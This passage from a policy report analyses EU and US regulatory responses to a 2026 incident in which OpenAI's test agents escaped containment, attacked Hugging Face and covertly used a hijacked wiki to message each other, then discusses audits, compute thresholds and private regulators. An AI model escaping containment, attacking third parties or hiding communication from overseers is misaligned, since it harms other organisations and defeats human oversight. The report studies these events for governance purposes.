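| 24 November | Uuk reports further questions to both companies |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings are close |

Accounts differ on how the EU found out. Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had told them about the incidents before announcing them publicly, Foo (2026) reported for Reuters. But Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act for the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Both accounts could be true, since the Commission would not necessarily share a confidential message with a member of Parliament. Hugging Face, the victim, seems to have learned who attacked it only after it had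 disclosed the attack.

It is also disputed whether OpenAI had to report the attack to the Commission. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting rules. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI was testing an unreleased model internally. He considers this a structural gap, because developers run their most demanding tests before release.

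The trade association DIGITAL SME points out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been released in Europe, so OpenAI had a duty to secure it and report serious incidents. OpenAI might argue that the agents had started before the model was on the European market, because the US government cleared Sol for a broad launch only on 8 July, eight days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

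If the duty applied, OpenAI had to meet the Code of Practice's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. The officials' statement shows that OpenAI told the Commission before it told the public, but not whether it met the deadline.

The Commission may have a stronger case on risk assessment than on reporting. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", sale or use. Including development would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 2(8) also does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but that argument is weaker because OpenAI had not meant to test the agents in the real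 world, even though they reached it.

The attack also happened before the Commission could impose fines. OpenAI's duties had applied since August 2025, but the company could argue that the Commission cannot punish conduct from before 2 August 2026. A failure that continued after that date, such as poor containment of models during tests, would be easier to penalise.

The Commission has escalated its enforcement slowly. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI providers to "get their house in order" and mentioned recalls as an option in extreme cases. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Euronews report that two companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies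 had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

By 4 December, 136 days after OpenAI's admission, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Bloomberg's sources expected it to do so in December or January, while a spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The delay is not unreasonable for a legal case against two large companies under an untested law. But METR's time horizon, a measure of the length of tasks AI models can complete, doubles in about 136 days, and OpenAI and Anthropic now sell different models from the ones that escaped.

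In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but would not say when it was filed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay". Without that date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI complied or whether the Commission is enforcing the deadline.

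### California's suit and the limits of the state laws

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

SB 53 would be a narrow basis for that allegation because it penalises broken promises, missing reports and misleading statements, but not carelessness in general. Ordinary law can let a court decide whether a company should have foreseen a harm and taken more care to prevent it, and the court's ruling could set a standard that OpenAI did not write.

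SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the attack to California as a loss of control. Such an incident is reportable only if it causes death or injury, which a break-in at a software platform would not normally do. The duty to report a model that deceives its developer might apply, because METR found that supposedly isolated agents had used an unsanctioned message board. The state could call that deception. The law exempts tests designed to provoke deception, but the exemption might not apply because OpenAI had set up this test to measure hacking rather than dishonesty. OpenAI could reply that the agents had only used a channel nobody had blocked.

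If OpenAI had no duty to report, the state would have had to rely on the company's quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, and could have waited as long as three months to learn of an attack on another company. California's law works best after a catastrophe or when a company breaks a clear promise. The Hugging Face attack apparently hurt nobody, but it was a serious warning, the kind of incident a regulator would most like to hear about early.

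New York and Illinois could not have acted under their own frontier laws because those laws have not yet taken effect. The laws' shorter reporting deadline would not have helped either, because both define a critical safety incident as California's law does.

### How an outside audit works

Regulators with few staff will depend on outsiders to check what companies tell them. An evaluator tests what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a protected network. An auditor checks whether a company has done what a standard requires.

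Suppose a developer's safety framework promises that only 50 named employees can copy its model's weights. An auditor would compare the list of names with the system's access records, watch some employees log in, and check whether former employees had lost access. If 60 accounts had access, the auditor would report a breach. If only the 50 named employees did, the company would pass, even if a security specialist would have allowed only ten. The Illinois audit will have the same weakness, because it will check developers against their own frameworks.

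Developers usually pay their own auditors. The Illinois law bans payment that depends on the audit's result, but a developer can still hire a more lenient auditor the following year. This gives auditors that want repeat business a reason to be lenient.

For evaluators, access and publication matter as much as payment. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares these voluntary arrangements with the two that are based on law.

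| | Who chooses the outsider | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | No veto for Anthropic, but it can require narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | Within an agreed scope | Assessors publish independently; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | The developer | Unredacted documents | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy |
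| EU model evaluation | The Commission | Can include weights, source code and everything employees can use | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets |

OpenAI's terms are better than they were in June, when the company had to approve METR's report before publication. Anthropic's terms are more generous to METR than OpenAI's, but Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. Even a narrow power to redact can let a company remove a lot, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment showed.

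Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom bank supervisors station inside banks. The METR staff may see as much as bank examiners do, but METR cannot order changes, and no law requires Anthropic to continue the arrangement. Bank examiners work for a public authority with power over the bank, and the bank cannot remove them because it dislikes a report.

### Who checks the auditors

Nobody has settled who is qualified to do independent assessments. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the White House accord requires them without defining independence or saying who may do them or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. An assessor might audit controls it had helped to design, or agree to examine so little that a favourable report means almost nothing, though customers could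 easily take it as approval of the whole system.

Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assurance, so she would benefit if developers had to hire accredited firms. But her criticism is sound, because the six companies have promised to hire auditors by 31 December, and without criteria the public will have no good way to tell how demanding each auditor is. Her proposals include disclosing commercial relationships before work begins, explaining methods, and having someone else review the quality of the audit. All three would be useful even without accreditation.

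Accreditation is harder to get right. Desai accepts that the work needs the expertise of both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, and assurance firms, which know how to examine a company's controls and records. A scheme designed around assurance firms could certify large audit firms that have never tested a frontier model and exclude small research groups that have. Accreditation also needs an agreed standard, which frontier testing still lacks. A regulator could start with the parts that are easier to define, such as conflicts of interest and minimum access, and add technical qualifications later.

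The EU has rules of this kind for the experts it appoints to evaluate models. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous twelve months. Developers can object to an appointment, but the Commission decides. The rule on contracts is sensible, but it could count against METR and Apollo Research, which have learned how to test frontier models partly through agreements with the companies that make them. The Commission doesn't have to reject everyone with such ties. If it applied the rule strictly, it might have to choose between evaluators with little experience and its own 36 staff.

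## How rules can be revised without passing a new law

The AI Office can act only against models that the AI Act covers, and coverage depends mainly on a compute threshold chosen in 2023. Governments can change such a threshold, or other parts of a rule, in several ways without passing a new law. They can also write rules that need less revision.

### Why compute thresholds go out of date

The threshold of 10^26 operations, now used by three US states and South Korea, first appeared in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the figure arbitrary, but there was some logic to both the American threshold and the EU's threshold of 10^25. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains that a government can set a threshold below, at or above the level of the largest existing models. In 2024 those models used between 10^25 and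 10^26 operations, so the American threshold applied only to future models, while the EU's applied to models already at the frontier, such as GPT-4, which used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations by Epoch AI's estimate.

A threshold can be set above, at or below the frontier, and each option has a drawback. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that models above the frontier may have new abilities that are hard to predict, and that models at the frontier may already be dangerous. A threshold below the frontier is the most cautious, but it may burden developers of harmless models.

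Any fixed threshold becomes less accurate as developers learn to train models more efficiently. Suppose each year they need only a third as many operations to reach a given capability. A capability that once took 10^26 operations would take about 4 × 10^24 three years later, which is below both thresholds. The thresholds also don't account for capability gains from the computation a model uses when it answers.

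More models cross the thresholds every year. Epoch AI's list, which runs to about the middle of 2025, has 33 models above 10^25 operations and another 22 that might be. Only two are above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3 and, on a speculative estimate, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. In May 2026, CSIS counted only about 18 models above 10^25. The counts differ partly because developers disclose little. Epoch AI rates nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision, and it inferred many of the others from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

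Forecasts are even less certain. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a central projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. CSIS knew of only three in May 2026, so the projection may be too high, or companies may have trained large models without disclosing them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, and between 103 and 306 above 10^25. A public register would at least show how many such models exist. Hadfield's *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) discusses registering frontier models as one way to equip governments to make rules later.

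Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to raise their training compute thresholds or regulate many more models. Raising a threshold keeps the number manageable but exempts more models that are dangerous despite using less compute. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler and colleagues, 2024) still supports using training compute because it is relatively easy to measure. A threshold therefore remains a sensible first filter, provided the regulator can also add dangerous models that fall below it.

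### Who can change a rule, and how fast

Flexible rules face two common objections. One is that companies may not know in advance what they must do, which makes the rules unfair to enforce and easier to challenge in court. The other is that whoever revises the rules is using power that voters gave to a legislature. The table shows the main tools for revising frontier rules and the checks on each.

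| Tool | Example | Who decides | Speed | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated amendment | The EU's compute threshold | European Commission | Months | Parliament or the Council can veto it |
| Designation | A model below the EU threshold | European Commission | No fixed waiting period | Reassessment and the courts |
| Review of a code | The Code of Practice | AI Office, with experts and companies | The first version took most of a year | Companies can decline to sign |
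| Annual report | Definitions in California's SB 53 | Legislature, on an agency's advice | A yearly report, then a bill | A full legislative vote |
| Expiry date | Three-year preemption in the June 2026 House draft | Congress | Fixed in advance | A vote to renew |
| Emergency order | The export directive to Anthropic | Commerce Department | Immediate | The courts, afterwards |

Delegated amendment deals with both objections fairly well. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the Commission can change the threshold and add new benchmarks without full parliamentary approval. But under Article 97 of the AI Act, Parliament and the Council each have three months to object, which they can extend by another three, and either can withdraw the Commission's power. Companies can use that time to prepare.

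California kept more control with its legislature. SB 53 tells the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. The department must consider whether developers could tell before training that a definition would cover them. It can only advise, and if acting on its advice took as long as enacting SB 53, a change recommended in January would become law in late September.

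Designation is better suited to efficient models that a threshold misses. The Commission can weigh a model's test results, its number of users and other criteria listed in the Act, and its Scientific Panel can alert it to a model. A developer may not know before training that its model will be designated, but the extra duties begin only after the Commission notifies the developer. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. The American framework, with its classified tests, gives companies less certainty.

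The AI Act requires the AI Office to help with reviews of the Code of Practice, particularly as standards emerge, but sets no date for a review. Companies should know about a revision in advance, since they will probably help write it. The greater risk is to democratic control, because signatories can threaten to leave the code if they dislike a new version.

An expiry date forces legislators to look at a rule again, but it is safer on exemptions and preemption clauses than on duties to report incidents or test models. If legislators do nothing, an expiring preemption clause gives the states their powers back, whereas an expiring safety duty leaves the public without its protection. A divided Congress could easily let a safety duty lapse. In 2002, Congress created a three-year federal backstop for terrorism insurance. It has renewed the programme several times, but let it lapse for almost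 two weeks in January 2015.

Emergency orders are the fastest tool and give companies the least notice, but an agency can still be slow to use them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded Boeing's 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after its second fatal crash but more than four months after the first. An emergency order for AI would be easier to defend if it lapsed after a few weeks unless the agency published its evidence or a court extended it. This limit would let officials act at once but stop them from turning an emergency measure into a permanent rule.

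### Rules that set an acceptable level of risk

A government can avoid some revisions by specifying the result it wants and leaving the method to the company. Regulatory scholars call this performance-based or outcome-based regulation. California's SB 53, by contrast, does not specify how low a developer's safety framework must keep risk.

Suppose a government required the chance of a model contributing to an attack that kills more than 50 people to be below 1 in 10,000 per year. That limit would not need updating when developers found a new training method or a better filter. The developer would have to show that its model met the limit, but could change its safeguards as often as it liked.

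It is hard to prove that a risk is very low from a clean record alone. As a statistical rule of thumb, if an event has never happened in *n* trials, one can be 95% confident that its probability is below 3/*n*. To show a yearly risk below 1 in 10,000 this way, the developer would need 30,000 years of combined experience with comparable models, which would take 300 years with a hundred models in use.

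Aviation regulators require a catastrophic aircraft failure to be "extremely improbable", usually taken to mean less than one in a billion per flight hour. Manufacturers show that a design meets this limit by combining the measured failure rates of parts and backup systems. Nobody has comparable rates for how AI models fail or how often criminals will try to misuse them. For now, a regulator would have to translate the acceptable risk into limits on what a model can do, and revise those limits as tests improved.

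An outcome-based rule supports democratic control, because a legislature can choose the acceptable risk itself. But it gives developers less certainty, because they know the target but not what evidence the regulator will accept. Medicines regulators solve this by judging the evidence before a drug goes on sale, which takes time. They can approve a drug early on limited evidence, but may then struggle to reverse the decision. The US Food and Drug Administration approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011 on condition that its maker run another trial. The trial showed no benefit in 2019, but the agency didn't withdraw its approval until 2023.

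### Hadfield and Clark's licensed private regulators

Outcome-based rules still require someone who can check the evidence. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark propose that governments license private companies and nonprofits to do the checking, an idea they first published in 2019. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which the scheme would regulate. They argue that legislatures lack the technical skill to write detailed AI rules, while industry standards bodies lack the democratic authority to make moral choices.

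Their example is the risk that someone could use a frontier model to make a biological weapon.

1. The government announces a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses.
2. A government-appointed expert group sets the standard. A company's tests must give "high confidence" that a model would not help non-state attackers produce dangerous toxins, even if they used the best available methods.
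3. Red-teaming companies apply with their own methods, and the group licenses several of them.
4. Each developer chooses one, pays it and follows its requirements. The government can authorise the private regulator to collect fines.
5. The expert group keeps checking the regulators' results, and suspends or revokes the licence of any that fall short.

A private regulator could change its tests as soon as attackers found a new technique, without waiting for a legislature. It would also have a commercial reason to invent cheaper and better tests. Hadfield and Clark expect some regulators to work in several countries, so that a developer could meet different national targets through a single regulator.

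The scheme addresses the worry about certainty reasonably well, because a developer could ask its regulator what to do. Its democratic safeguards are weaker than they first appear, because elected officials would set only the broad goal. The expert group would decide what counts as "high confidence" and "not vulnerable", which would determine how much risk the public bears. A legislature could keep more control by setting a numerical limit or requiring the group to publish its reasons.

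Competition between regulators may also be hard to sustain. Hadfield and Clark accept that a market with only two or three AI companies could not support many regulators. Frontier AI has about five leading developers, which is not many more. If three regulators shared them, each would have one or two clients. Losing one might cost a regulator half its income, so it would have a strong reason to be lenient.

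Private regulation can go wrong, as it did in finance and aviation. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave high ratings to securities that later failed. Hadfield and Clark blame a lack of government supervision and the agencies' protection from liability for their mistakes. They also cite the 737 MAX, which the FAA certified while relying heavily on Boeing's own staff, without enough money to supervise them properly. In their view, private regulators can work only if governments pay for strong oversight.

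In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026), a law professor, draws a different lesson from the credit-rating agencies. Companies that issued securities chose and paid the agencies, and could shop around for a good rating. AI developers could do the same with private regulators. Weil adds that a government with enough expertise to catch lenient regulators would need private ones much less. That somewhat overstates the problem, since checking five regulators takes fewer people than writing and running every test, but the government would still need experts who can tell a good test from a bad one.

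*Both eyes open* (2023) uses a game-theory model to compare ways for the government to reward private regulators. It warns against rewarding them only when they catch unsafe behaviour, because companies adapt and the regulators then have less reason to improve their methods. It recommends paying them unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught, which again requires a government able to spot what they missed.

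Finance also offers a model with closer public supervision. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, describes growing support for an AI version of FINRA, the private body that writes rules for American brokers and disciplines them. The Securities and Exchange Commission reviews FINRA's rules and keeps authority over its important decisions. FINRA has no competitors, so brokers cannot switch to a more lenient one, but FINRA also faces no competitive pressure to improve its methods.

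### Independent verification organisations

American legislators have adapted the idea under the name of independent verification organisations (IVOs). Its main promoter is Fathom, a nonprofit led by Freedman. After the July cyberattacks, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argued that the public knew about the attacks only because the companies had chosen to disclose them, and that no independent institution would have found them otherwise.

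Some federal proposals stay fairly close to the original scheme. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, under the June House draft, IVOs licensed by CAISI would monitor frontier models for catastrophic risk and report violations to the US Attorney General and participating states. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would have required the largest developers to hire an IVO.

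The states have been more cautious. Connecticut's pilot is voluntary and allows up to five IVOs, whose certification would help a company in court but not fully protect it, Weil reports. Virginia has only ordered a study of the idea, due by November 2026, according to the policy tracker PRIA.

California's SB 813 changed the most. An early version would have let the Attorney General approve private bodies to certify models. If a certified model injured someone, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Legislators removed that presumption. Under the version Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

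SB 813 does not require any developer to hire an IVO or undergo an audit, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to "new audit requirements". The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), also sets no level of safety for an IVO to check. It therefore lets California accredit expert auditors, which is useful because their qualifications are unclear, but it does not create a market of private regulators.

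The accreditation rules are easy to revise. The state's Government Operations Agency must regularly review its criteria for IVOs and update them as technology and best practice change. It must publish the criteria and report to the legislature on the working groups that help develop them, which must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. An IVO can take payment from the developer it assesses, as long as the amount does not depend on the result.

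The agency has until January 2028, 479 days after the signing, to write the criteria. At the 131-day rate, METR's time horizon would double almost four times in that period. A companion law, AB 1405, requires a state register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from covered audits after that, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing.

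Weil would replace IVOs with insurers. If developers had to carry liability insurance, an insurer that misjudged a model's safety would have to pay for the harm, which would give it a reason to test carefully. The insurer could revise its terms every year, or sooner if the developer trained a much larger model. Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation, is a precedent. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers worried about electricity.

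Insurance would work best for moderate and fairly likely harms, such as a model breaking into another company's computers. It would help less with the catastrophes that frontier laws mainly target. No insurer could pay for a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so premiums would not reflect the full risk. Weil accepts that governments would still have to supervise those risks directly.
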